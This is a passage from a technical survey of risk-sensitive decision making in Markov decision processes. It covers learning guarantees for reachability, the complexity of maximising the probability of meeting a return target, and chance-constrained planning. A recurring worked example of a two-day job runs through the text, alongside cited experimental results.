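The impossibility proof relies on transitions out of a loop being arbitrarily unlikely, so one remedy is to assume that every possible transition has at least some known probability p_min. If an action can leave a suspected loop, the probability that the learner tries it n times without seeing it do so is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For p_min = 0.01, 688 attempts bring this below 0.001. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), Brázdil and colleagues proposed a PAC algorithm of this kind for reachability in 2014, and Ashok and colleagues later developed one that can report its current bounds at any time.

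The same survey of earlier work describes an algorithm by Fu and Topcu that instead requires the learner to know which transitions are possible. With this knowledge, the learner could immediately identify the right action in the two look-alike processes. But if each action could lead to either the goal or the dead end, the learner would still have to see many rare escapes to compare their frequencies. Fu and Topcu's guarantee also depends on how long the process takes to settle into a steady pattern.

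Without such knowledge, a learner can still converge to the best policy. In stage k, Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm guesses that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and collects enough samples to keep both ε and δ at 1/2ᵏ if the guess is correct. The guess is eventually low enough to be correct. Later, ε falls below the gap between the best deterministic memoryless policy and the next best, so any such policy within ε of the best must itself be optimal. The failure probabilities of all the later stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage onwards every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

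The learner does not detect when it has reached that stage. In tests on nine standard problems, the success rate of the learned policy typically settled by the second stage. On one problem, the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm had found a good policy long before the bounds could show that it was good.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents Quasar, a Q-learning algorithm that converges without estimating transition probabilities. It uses no discount factor and fixes values at 1 in goal states and 0 in other terminal states. It stores one estimate and one counter per state-action pair, whereas a learner that estimates the whole model must also store a number for each possible next state. Errors shrink with each update because every episode must eventually end, rather than because of a discount factor as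 in discounted Q-learning. The proof measures these errors relative to the expected time until the episode ends.

The proof requires that the non-terminal states contain no end components, so it does not cover the choice between staying and trying. Merging end components would remove this restriction, but a learner would first have to discover which transitions are possible. The two look-alike processes have no such components, since either action eventually leaves the starting state. Quasar therefore converges on both, but no single bound on the time it needs holds for every p.

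The same problem arises even when checking a given policy. One way to prove that a policy reaches its goal with probability 1 is to find a ranking supermartingale, a function of the state that falls on average at every step until the agent reaches the goal. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that no algorithm can reliably learn such a function from a number of samples that depends only on the numbers of states and actions and the permitted failure probability.

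## Maximising the probability that the return meets a target

The threshold probability of a policy is the probability that its return is at least a given target. A driver with a plane to catch, for example, cares much more about the probability of arriving before the gate closes than about the average journey time. This example comes from *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011), which studies how hard the threshold probability is to maximise. When an agent incurs costs instead of earning rewards, the equivalent aim is to maximise the probability of staying within a budget.

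Researchers on decision processes took up this objective in the 1990s. White (1993) and Wu and Lin (1999) minimised the probability that a discounted return falls short of a target. Bouakiz and Kebir, in *Target-level criterion in Markov decision-processes* (1995), studied the step-by-step equations for the probability of exceeding a target. For processes that never end, they characterised the best achievable probabilities as a maximal solution of those equations. Yu, Lin and Yan (1998) studied how an agent with undiscounted costs can maximise its probability of reaching a goal before its total cost passes a limit.

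### The remaining target as part of the state

Let F(s, x) be the highest probability of collecting at least x between state s and the end of the episode. If the next reward is r, the agent still needs x − r, so

F(s, x) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) F(s′, x − r),

where p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a brings reward r and leads to s′, and the sum runs over all possible pairs of s′ and r. At a terminal state, F is 1 if x is 0 or less, and 0 otherwise.

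This augments the state with the remaining target instead of the reward accumulated so far. Each pair (s, x) of state and remaining target is a state of a larger process, whose goal states are the terminal ones with x ≤ 0. The problem is then to maximise the probability of reaching a goal state, so some deterministic policy that depends only on s and x is optimal.

Dumas's hard updates also subtract each reward from the target, and they can miss a target for the mean return because the agent cannot achieve the remainder from some later states. The subtraction causes no such problem here, because F is only the agent's highest probability of achieving x − r, which does not have to be achievable.

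In the two-day job with a target of 7, the recursion gives these probabilities of success on day two:

| Day one's pay | Still needed | Rest | Work steadily | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The best policy gambles after a 0 and works steadily after a 6. It reaches 7 with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4 and corresponds to the corner (7.5, 0.75) of the hexagon of achievable results.

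An agent that ignores day one's pay reaches 7 with probability 0 if it rests on day two and 1/2 if it works steadily or gambles. Choosing among these actions at random does not raise the probability above 1/2, because the result is an average of the three probabilities. Xu and Mannor use the same argument to show that randomisation never raises the highest achievable probability of meeting a threshold.

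The same recursion covers every other target:

| Target | Highest probability of meeting it |
|---|---|
| up to 4 | 1 |
| above 4, up to 10 | 3/4 |
| above 10, up to 16 | 1/4 |
| above 16 | 0 |

A designer who asks for 7 could therefore ask for 10 without lowering the probability of success. A quantile query finds the most demanding target that an agent can meet with a given probability. For a probability of 3/4, the answer here is 10.

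With a target of 12, an agent that earned nothing on day one cannot reach it, so all three actions score 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer a further 10 to nothing. Maximising the threshold probability is the same as maximising the expected value of a step function of the return, which is flat on either side of the target.

### Counting subsets

The recursion is fast when only a few values of x can occur. When there are many, even computing the threshold probability of a fixed policy can be hard.

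Suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance of receiving each of three payments, 2, 3 and 7. The mean total is half of 12, or 6. The probability of receiving at least 9 is 3/8, because three of the eight equally likely subsets of the payments are large enough: 2 and 7, 3 and 7, and all three. With 50 payments, computing the mean still takes only 50 additions, but there are about a thousand trillion subsets to check. The recursion groups subsets with the same sum, but this saves little work if most of the sums are different, as they are when each payment is double the previous one.

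No method is likely to avoid this difficulty, because *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems* (Haase and Kiefer, 2015) proves that deciding whether at least K subsets of a list of numbers have a sum of at most B is PP-complete. The main idea is to find the number of subsets with a particular sum by subtraction. In the example, three subsets sum to at least 9 and two to at least 10, so exactly one sums to 9. Counting the subsets with a given sum is as hard as counting the assignments that make a logical formula true, so a fast way to answer threshold questions would also give a fast way to count those assignments.

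A standard reference on NP-completeness had listed the subset question as NP-hard but left open whether it is in NP. If it were in NP, a large family of complexity classes would collapse into a much smaller one, which most researchers think unlikely. The same classification applies to the practical problem of deciding whether the sum of several independent random delays in a computer network meets a deadline with a given probability.

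These results concern exact answers. About 18,400 simulated episodes are enough to estimate any fixed policy's threshold probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many coins there are. If the probability is very close to 1/2, the estimate may not show whether it is above 1/2, but few applications need that precision. Simulation does not remove the need to search for a good policy.

### Adding choices

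Xu and Mannor prove that this search is NP-hard by translating the knapsack problem into a decision process. In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the question is whether some selection has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W.

In the translated process, the agent considers the items one at a time. If it skips an item, it moves on without risk. If it takes an item of weight w, it earns the item's value, then continues with probability 1/2^w. With the remaining probability, it incurs a penalty so large that it can no longer reach V. The probability of never incurring the penalty is therefore 1/2 raised to the total weight taken, and a policy reaches V with probability at least 1/2^W exactly when its selection solves the knapsack problem.

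Suppose the items have weights 1, 2 and 3 and values 3, 4 and 6, with V = 9 and W = 4. The agent can earn 9 by taking the first and third items, which succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, or 1/2^4. The second and third items are worth 10, but the agent survives taking both with probability only 1/32.

The proof has a gap when weights are large. The denominator of 1/2^w is about w binary digits long, so an item of weight one million becomes a probability with about a million binary digits. The translation is therefore efficient only for knapsack problems with small weights, which are easy to solve. The theorem still holds, because the coin-flip problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The coin-flip problem involves no choices, so it has only one policy, and the hardness therefore applies whether or not policies may use memory or randomise.

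Choices make the problem harder still. Haase and Kiefer's *The Odds of Staying on Budget* proves that the problem of staying within a budget is PSPACE-complete in acyclic processes. It belongs to PSPACE because an algorithm can solve it with little memory by working through the recursion one path at a time and recomputing values of F instead of storing them. This may take exponential time, but the algorithm only has to remember the current path.

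The hardness proof starts from a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to add the next number on a list to a running total. The first player wins if the final total is exactly T. If the numbers are 5, 3, 3 and 0, and T is 8, she can always win by adding 5, then adding the second 3 only if her opponent left out the first. In general, deciding whether the first player can always win is PSPACE-complete. If coin flips replace the opponent, she can win with probability 1 exactly when she could beat every opponent, because the coins might produce any sequence of replies.

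This shows that hitting an exact total is hard, but an agent with a budget only has to keep its total cost within that budget. Haase and Kiefer therefore add an incentive to accumulate cost. Whenever the agent incurs a cost, the episode ends early with a tiny probability proportional to that cost, which counts as a success if the total is within the budget. An episode that does not end early exceeds the budget at the last step and fails. The probability of success is then roughly proportional to the total cost, up to the budget, so the best policy tries to make the total cost equal the budget.

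The need to remember the running total is central to the difficulty. If some optimal policy always depended only on the original state, one could write it down compactly and check it with a single PP query. Every problem in PSPACE would then reduce to guessing a short answer and checking it this way, which most researchers doubt. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* calls optimal policies "memoryless", but they may depend on the accumulated cost, so they are history-dependent in the original process.

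### Cycles

A process with cycles lets the agent take very long paths. A budget of a billion needs only ten digits, but an agent that pays 1 each time it goes round a loop can go round a billion times before using it up. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* covers these processes too, on the assumption that the agent eventually reaches the end with probability 1 under every policy. It also allows combinations of limits on the total, such as "between 50 and 60" or "exactly 100". The classes for non-negative whole-number costs are as follows:

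| Process | One limit on the total | Combinations of limits |
|---|---|---|
| No choices, no cycles | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| No choices, cycles | PP-hard, in the counting hierarchy | PosSLP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Choices, no cycles | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Choices and cycles | PSPACE-hard, in EXP | EXP-complete |

PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, ends with a positive number. It is difficult because repeated multiplication can produce numbers far too long to write out. The counting hierarchy is a family of complexity classes built on PP and contained in PSPACE. Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2016) prove in *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* that quantile queries without choices are in the counting hierarchy, which is evidence that they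 are not PSPACE-hard. The result carries over to queries about a single budget because each kind of query can be used to answer the other. For example, one can answer a quantile query by testing single budgets and repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets.

Haase and Kiefer left open the exact complexity class for a single budget in a process with choices and cycles. In *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, Piribauer and Baier (2023) still give only the two bounds in the table.

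It is much easier to check whether an agent can meet a target with certainty. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) notes that with non-negative costs, one can decide in polynomial time whether an agent can stay within a budget with probability 1, or with probability above 0. In the two-day job, for example, the agent can guarantee a return of 4 and has some chance of 16. A single backward pass finds each number by using each action's worst outcome (for 4) or best outcome (for 16) instead of the average.

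### Gains and losses

When rewards can be positive or negative and the process has cycles, the running total can rise and fall without limit, so the planner cannot restrict the augmented process to a finite number of totals. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide if the highest probability of meeting the target in such a process is above a stated value.

Piribauer and Baier show that an algorithm for the threshold problem would also solve the Positivity problem, which number theorists have failed to settle for decades. The Positivity problem asks whether every term is at least 0 in a sequence where each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous few, as in the Fibonacci numbers. They build small processes in which the agent's best choices reproduce such a sequence, so whether the highest threshold probability exceeds a certain value depends on whether the sequence ever becomes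 negative. Solving the Positivity problem even for sequences that use the previous six terms would be a major breakthrough in number theory.

The difficulty does not arise in acyclic processes with a finite number of possible rewards. Their episodes have a maximum length, so only finitely many totals can occur, whatever the signs of the rewards.

Discounting also complicates the problem because the remaining target after a reward r becomes (x − r)/γ, which is rarely a whole number, and the number of possible values can keep growing with every step. Rewards far in the future hardly affect the return, so Xu and Mannor suggest cutting the process off after a long time. This gives good approximations, but an exact answer may depend on arbitrarily distant rewards if the return can come arbitrarily close to the target. Randour and colleagues link the exact problem for several discounted targets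 to another problem that nobody knows how to decide.

### When a table is small enough

Xu and Mannor's algorithm for whole-number rewards applies the recursion directly. If an episode lasts T steps and no reward exceeds K in absolute value, the running total lies between −TK and TK. The augmented process therefore has about 2TK states for each original state, which makes the algorithm pseudo-polynomial. With 30 days and daily gains or losses of up to a billion, each original state becomes about 60 billion states.

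This is consistent with PSPACE-hardness, because the hardness proofs use costs with many digits. When rewards are non-negative, the planner can also stop counting once the total reaches the target, so a small target keeps the table small even if some rewards are huge.

Episode length matters in the same way. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, consider an agent that must reach a goal within H steps. If H is no larger than a polynomial in the size of the process, finding the best first action takes polynomial time. If the input gives H as a binary number, the same task is EXP-hard, because H can be exponentially large and the probabilities can need exponentially many digits. Even maximising the ordinary expected reward over H steps becomes EXP-complete. The claim that planning for the mean is easy therefore assumes a moderate number of steps, or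 a process that either runs forever with discounting or ends on its own.

These results do not settle the open case of a single budget with choices and cycles, even though a step limit is a budget in which every step uses one unit, because they answer a different question. Balaji and colleagues ask which action is best, and the difference between two actions may be too small to write down in a reasonable number of digits. Haase and Kiefer ask whether the highest probability reaches a threshold that is part of the input, so the threshold's digits count towards the length of the problem.

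When rewards are not whole numbers, Xu and Mannor round each one down to a multiple of a small unit. The resulting policy is at least as likely to reach the target V as any policy is to reach V + ε, and the running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

This guarantee can be weak. In the two-day job, the highest probability of reaching 10 is 3/4, but for 10.1 it is only 1/4. With a target of 10 and an ε of 0.1, the theorem therefore guarantees a success probability of only 1/4. The algorithm would find the best policy if the rounding unit divided 4, 6 and 10 exactly. But if a coarse unit rounded the steady pay of 4 down to 3.95, the algorithm would wrongly count earning 6 and then doing steady work as falling short of 10. A designer who can accept slightly less than the target should therefore lower the target before rounding.

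### Several thresholds at once

A designer may care about more than one point of the return's distribution. Randour and colleagues study percentile queries, in which the problem is to decide whether a single policy can meet several requirements of the form "the total is at least v with probability at least α". For example, a traveller may want to arrive within one time limit on half of all trips and within a longer limit on 95% of them. The requirements can also cover different quantities, such as travel time and fuel.

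Suppose that the return from the two-day job should be at least 7 with probability 0.6 and at least 4 with probability 0.9. After earning 6, the agent should work steadily, since this guarantees 10. After earning 0, it could work steadily or gamble:

| After earning 0 | Probability of at least 7 | Probability of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Work steadily | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Neither choice meets both requirements. If the agent gambles with probability g and otherwise works steadily, the two probabilities become 0.5 + g/4 and 1 − g/4. Both requirements hold only when g = 0.4. An agent may therefore have to randomise when it has several thresholds, though never when it has only one.

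To answer such a query, a planner adds the running totals to the state. Each requirement then concerns the probability of reaching a particular set of states, so the linear program over state-action frequencies applies. When all the requirements concern the same total, the sets are nested (a return of at least 7 is also at least 4), so adding requirements does not cause exponential growth.

For non-negative amounts, Randour and colleagues give an algorithm that takes time polynomial in the size of the process and exponential in the size of the query. This is consistent with the problem being PSPACE-hard even for a query with one requirement, because the query includes the targets. The number of whole numbers up to a target is exponential in the target's number of digits, so the algorithm has time to fill in a table entry for each one. For a fixed query, the running time is polynomial in the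 size of the process, so a planner can handle large processes.

If amounts can be positive or negative, no algorithm can answer all queries about four quantities. The proof encodes a simple computer with two counters as a decision process, using two quantities to track each counter. The agent can meet the requirements with certainty only if it simulates the computer faithfully and the computer runs for ever. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program runs for ever, so none can decide all these queries.

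For discounted returns, an algorithm can answer an approximate version of the question, in which either answer is allowed when the targets are within a small margin ε of what is achievable. This version is still NP-hard, but for a single requirement the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the numbers and in 1/ε.

### From budget tables to learned policies

Yu, Lin and Yan solved their problem in 1998 with a form of value iteration that updates every pair of state and remaining budget in each round. *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, 2014) made this much faster by updating the pairs in a better order. Since any positive cost reduces the remaining budget, the agent can return to the same pair only through zero-cost actions. The planner can therefore group the pairs that can reach one another through such actions, and solve each group once, after solving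 all the groups it leads to.

One of their algorithms, TVI-DFS, starts from the initial state and budget and explores only the pairs of state and budget that the agent can reach. Another, TVI-DP, starts from the goal with a budget of 0 and works up to the full budget. TVI-DP also gives the best policy for every smaller budget, so it suits problems in which the budget may change at the last moment.

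Hou and colleagues tested the methods on random processes with 10,000 states, one goal state and costs between 0 and 100. They compared them with value iteration and with functional value iteration, an earlier method for a wider range of objectives. The budget in each row below is a multiple of the lowest expected cost, and the times are in seconds:

| Budget | Highest probability of success | Value iteration | Functional value iteration | TVI-DFS | TVI-DP |
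|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 0.38 | 146 | 181 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 times | 0.64 | 478 | 1,307 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 1.5 times | 0.79 | 941 | 3,935 | 27.6 | 15.3 |

The times for value iteration exclude the time spent building the augmented process. With a budget equal to the lowest expected cost, TVI-DFS had to solve 28.7 million groups, although the original process had only 10,000 states.

TVI-DP lost its advantage when there were many goal states, because it searches backwards from each of them. On random processes with 100 goal states and the smallest budget tested, a quarter of the lowest expected cost, TVI-DFS took 0.014 seconds and TVI-DP took 0.171. On a network-maintenance task from a 2011 planning competition, with the budget equal to the lowest expected cost, TVI-DFS took 27 seconds, value iteration 224 and TVI-DP 480. The tests ran on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of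 memory, and several of the competition tasks had to be made smaller to fit. Faster hardware would reduce these times, but the number of pairs would still grow with the budget.

*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses the same augmented state to optimise value-at-risk, which is a quantile of the return. It minimises the probability that the return is at most a given level. Once a planner knows the lowest probability for every level, it can read off the best quantile, as in the table of targets for the two-day job.

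*R2L* (2025) applies the recursion to reinforcement learning. It defines q(s, a, ρ) as the probability that the return after taking action a in state s is at least ρ, and treats finding the best policy as a standard reinforcement learning problem with ρ in the state. An agent can then use existing algorithms to learn from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. The remaining target doesn't affect an action's reward or the next state, so the agent can use each recorded step to update its estimates for every value of ρ. In the two-day job, if the agent earns 6 on the first day and 4 from steady work on the second, the second day shows that it would have met any target up to 10, whatever its actual target was.

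## Chance constraints

An agent that only maximises its probability of reaching 7 has no reason to earn more than 7. Many planners care mainly about average profit or cost, but can accept some unwanted event only if it is rare. Chance-constrained planning optimises one quantity while keeping the probability of such an event at or below a stated limit.

Charnes, Cooper and Symonds developed chance constraints in the 1950s for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule heating oil production without knowing how cold the winter would be. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* describes their model of that problem, and Charnes and Cooper generalised the approach in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) gives conditions under which a planner can replace the random problem with an ordinary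 convex one. For example, if demand for oil is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, keeping the probability of a shortage at or below 5% means stocking at least 116.5 units.

If the risk of a shortage is 5% in each of twelve independent months, the probability of at least one shortage in the year is 46%. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) therefore limits the probability that any constraint is violated, instead of setting a separate limit for each one. This joint form suits most sequences of decisions, since one failure, such as a crash during a journey, can ruin the whole sequence.

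### The best average with a 60% chance of 7

Suppose the agent with the two-day job should earn as much as possible on average, but must reach 7 with probability at least 0.6. Only one of the nine deterministic policies with memory meets the constraint, which is to gamble after a 0 and work steadily after a 6. This policy averages 7.5 and reaches 7 with probability 0.75.

This is more reliable than necessary, so the agent can give up some reliability for pay. After a 6, gambling pays 1 more on average than steady work, but reaches the target only half the time. If the agent gambles with probability 0.6 after a 6, and always gambles after a 0, then

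probability of at least 7 = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6, and
mean return = 3 + ½ × 5 + ½ × (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5) = 7.8.

No policy does better, because this point lies on the edge of the hexagon of achievable results, between the corners (7.5, 0.75) and (8, 0.5).

Randomising between policies does not help an agent that only maximises its probability of reaching 7. It can help under a constraint, because the mixture may include a policy that would break the constraint if used alone. Here that policy is to gamble every time, which averages 8 but reaches 7 with probability only 0.5. Mixing in the more reliable policy raises the overall probability of reaching 7 enough to meet the constraint.

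A planner can find the mixture by paying the agent a bonus λ for reaching 7. After a 6, steady work is worth 4 + λ and gambling is worth 5 + λ/2. The agent gambles if λ is below 2, works steadily if λ is above 2, and is indifferent at λ = 2, where the planner can choose the mixture that gives a probability of 0.6. The bonus is a Lagrange multiplier, and its value of 2 means that each extra percentage point of probability lowers average pay by 0.02.

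Allowing randomisation can also make planning easier. Savas and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard when an agent has limits on several discounted costs. Linear programming solves the randomised version in polynomial time.

The 0.6 is an average over the agent's random choices. The agent could get the same result by choosing one of the two policies at random before day one. In 60% of episodes, it would then follow a policy with only a 50% chance of reaching 7. That may be acceptable to someone who does the job every week, but less so to someone who does it once.

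### When the event is a failure state

The difficulty of planning under a chance constraint depends on the event whose probability is constrained. One kind of chance constraint limits the probability of entering a failure state, such as a collision. Whether an episode is safe depends on its whole path, but the agent only needs to remember one extra bit, a flag that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 when the agent enters a failure state. The expected final value of the flag is the probability of staying safe, so the objective and the constraint are both expected totals. The linear program over state-action frequencies can therefore solve the problem, and the flag at most doubles the number of states.

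Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, use the same flag with backward induction. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a bonus λ for ending with the flag at 1.
2. Use backward induction to minimise the expected cost minus this bonus.
3. Raise λ if the resulting policy is not safe enough, and otherwise lower it, halving the range of possible values each time.
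4. Mix the policies from the two ends of the range so that the probability of staying safe equals the required level.

Mixing two deterministic policies is provably enough, and the bound on the excess cost provably halves with each repetition. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) extends the flag to tasks in which the agent must reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. The flag then has three values, which show whether the agent has failed, is still on its way or has arrived safely.

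### When the event is a low return

The other kind of chance constraint limits the probability that the return falls below a target, as in the two-day job. Xu and Mannor define the problem as

maximise E[return] subject to P(return ≥ V) ≥ α.

Even deciding whether any policy meets the constraint requires solving the threshold problem, so the constrained problem is NP-hard. Haase and Kiefer's PSPACE-hardness result for acyclic processes also applies to it for the same reason.

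Because a single bit of memory is no longer enough, Xu and Mannor add the running total to the state, as they do for the threshold problem. They give two rewards at the end of the episode. One is the total, and the other is 1 if the total is at least V and 0 otherwise. They then maximise the mean of the first while keeping the mean of the second at or above α, which is again a linear program. This algorithm is also pseudo-polynomial when the rewards are whole numbers. The best policy may have to randomise, but it depends only on the time, the current state and the running total.

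### Splitting the risk over time

Before planners used a safety flag, they commonly replaced the joint constraint with a stricter one that is easier to handle. If p₁, …, p_N are the probabilities of being in an unsafe state at each step, then

P(unsafe at some step) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N.

By Boole's inequality, the probability of violating a constraint at one or more steps is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step. An agent that keeps this sum within the limit therefore keeps the joint probability within it too. An article in Tech Briefs calls the method risk allocation because it distributes the permitted risk among the steps. The shares need not be equal, so the agent can take most of its risk at the step where risk is most useful.

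The sum is the expected number of unsafe steps. It overstates the probability of failure whenever one episode can contain several unsafe steps:

| Case | Sum | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent steps, each with a 1% risk | 10% | 9.6% |
| Ten independent steps, each with a 5% risk | 50% | 40% |
| A 2% chance of entering an unsafe area and staying for five steps | 10% | 2% |

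The approximation can also rank policies wrongly. In an example from Schmid and Fochesato's paper, one policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps and then staying unsafe, while another has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. The probabilities of being unsafe at each step sum to 0.3 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second, so a planner that adds them prefers the second if the costs are equal, although it fails twice as often. The flag makes the sum exact by counting only the first unsafe step.

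*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) bases a planning algorithm on the sum. The algorithm gives the agent a penalty λ for every unsafe step, finds the best policy by backward induction, and adjusts λ until the sum is within the limit. This usually takes 10 to 30 rounds. Setting a limit on probability, rather than choosing λ by hand, suits space agencies because they tend to state their requirements as probabilities. For instance, when the rovers Spirit and Opportunity approached Mars, operators decided whether to correct the course after checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

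In a test with 50 steps on a map with obstacles, the approximation had little downside. With a limit of 10%, the sum for the chosen policy was 8.7%, and the agent failed in 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs. With a limit of 1%, it failed in 0.81%.

Ono and colleagues also planned a landing on real Martian terrain, using a grid of four million possible landing points, to minimise the distance a rover would have to drive to visit a set of scientific targets. With a risk limit of 1%, the lander aimed near one target, with an expected drive of 638 metres and a risk of 0.99%. With a limit of 0.1%, it aimed near another target with fewer obstacles nearby. The expected drive rose to 645 metres, but the risk fell to 0.016%, far below the limit. As λ increased, the best landing point jumped from one target to the other, so no value of λ gave a risk near 0.1%. The two-day job has a similar jump at λ =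 2. Ono and colleagues choose the policy on the safe side of the jump, but a mixture of the policies on either side could use the rest of the permitted risk.

The approximation works much worse when the permitted risk is large. Schmid and colleagues planned a route for a vehicle whose lowest-cost positions were unsafe. With a required safety probability of 0.6, their exact method found a policy with a cost of 4,122, while the method that adds probabilities found one with a cost of 5,822. With a required probability of 0.1, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. The approximation is therefore reasonable for a spacecraft with a 1% risk limit, but a poor choice for a task in which failure is common and tolerable.

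### Using up the permitted failures

Like an aspiration, a chance constraint sets a level that is enough. The agent in the two-day job gains nothing by reaching 7 with probability above 0.6. Charnes and Cooper also drew a link to Simon's satisficing, but for a different model, in which a firm maximises its probability of reaching a satisfactory level.

Unlike an agent with only an aspiration, a chance-constrained agent still maximises its expected return. An agent that accepts any policy with a success probability of at least 0.6 could average anything from 6 to 7.8. The chance-constrained agent must average 7.8, so it fails as often as the constraint allows. After earning 6, it could guarantee a total of 10, but 60% of the time it gambles instead.

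The agent may even fail on purpose. In one of Schmid and Fochesato's examples, a vehicle that has entered a forbidden area keeps driving through it, because leaving would not restore the flag. In another, a fishery has to keep its stock above a critical level for 100 steps with probability 0.75. When the stock seems likely to collapse anyway, the best policy is to catch whatever is left. Under the method that adds probabilities, the agent still overfishes deliberately, but it waits until near the end, when a collapse incurs few penalties.

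Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, argue that the cost of a failed run is often irrelevant, as with the fuel an airline saves when a plane crashes. In their example, an agent can either fail at no cost or incur a cost of 1 for a 50% chance of success, and it must succeed with probability at least 0.25. Under a standard chance constraint, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to try half the time and give up otherwise.

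Their alternative counts only the cost of successful runs. The agent may also exclude some successful runs, as long as those it counts still have the required total probability. Without this option, it could lower its cost by turning a high-cost success into a failure. In the small example, trying every time is now as good as giving up half the time, and a second optimisation selects the safest of the equally good policies.

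They tested the idea on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target past obstacles with probability 0.6, using as little propulsion as possible. Under the standard constraint, most failed runs stayed near the start, with an average cost below 1. The table gives the average cost of successful runs on four maps:

| Map | Standard constraint | Counting only successes, backward induction | Counting only successes, learned policy |
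|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple with a narrow slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

The change requires more memory than a safety flag, because the agent has to track its accumulated cost. The planner combined 2,500 positions with 225 levels of accumulated cost. Constraints on failure states therefore lose much of their computational advantage over constraints on the return.

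### Hidden states and learned policies

All these planners assume the agent can observe its state. An agent that sees only part of its state must plan with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state given what the agent has observed. The agent may not know whether it has already failed, so the safety flag becomes part of the hidden state. Adding the risks at each step still gives a valid bound, because each risk is the total probability the belief assigns to unsafe states at that step. But the agent can have infinitely many beliefs, which makes planning much harder with or without a chance constraint.

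The learned policies in the table come from soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. A bonus that arrives only at the end of a successful run is hard to learn from. Schmid and colleagues therefore first train the agent with a large bonus from random starting positions, so that it learns to succeed as often as possible. They then train it from the real starting position, and finally adjust the bonus until the agent succeeds about 60% of the time.

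This procedure does not limit failures during training, so it should be run in a simulator. The evidence that the trained policy meets the constraint is an estimate from 1,000 simulated runs, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. For backward induction on a grid, by contrast, they prove a lower bound on the probability of staying safe in the real, continuous process. The possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to the width of the grid cells if the transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state. Setting a slightly stricter safety constraint than required can compensate for it.

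Learning also gave worse results on three of the four maps, where successful runs had slightly higher costs than under the standard constraint. On the map with the slit, the learned policy never used the shortcut, perhaps because training began with the safest possible behaviour. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes, while backward induction took less than two minutes for each value of λ. Learning should have an advantage in larger problems, because the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A vehicle described by six numbers instead of two, with 50 grid cells for each, would have more than 15 billion states before the planner added the accumulated cost.

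## Targets as attitudes to risk

Economists usually describe an attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible return. Expected utility theory recommends the lottery with the highest average utility. If the function is concave, like a square root, each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. A person with such a function is risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a lottery with the same mean. A person with a convex function is risk-seeking, and a person with a linear function is risk-neutral and considers only the mean.

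The threshold probability is also an expected utility, with a utility function that is 0 below the target and 1 at or above it. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), which formalises Simon's satisficing in the proof-checking language Lean 4, instead counts only returns strictly above the target. In the two-day job, the agent can reach at least 10 with probability 3/4, but can exceed 10 with probability only 1/4.

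### Utility as the probability of meeting a random target

People often do not know exactly how much will be enough. A company that has to satisfy its customers, for example, may have only a rough idea of what they require. Suppose that the target T is random and independent of the return X, and let U(x) = P(T ≤ x), the probability that a return of x is enough. Then

P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = Σ P(X = x) × U(x) = E[U(X)].

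The first step requires the target to be independent of the return, so that knowing the return doesn't change the probabilities of the different targets. An agent that maximises its probability of meeting such a random target therefore maximises an expected utility.

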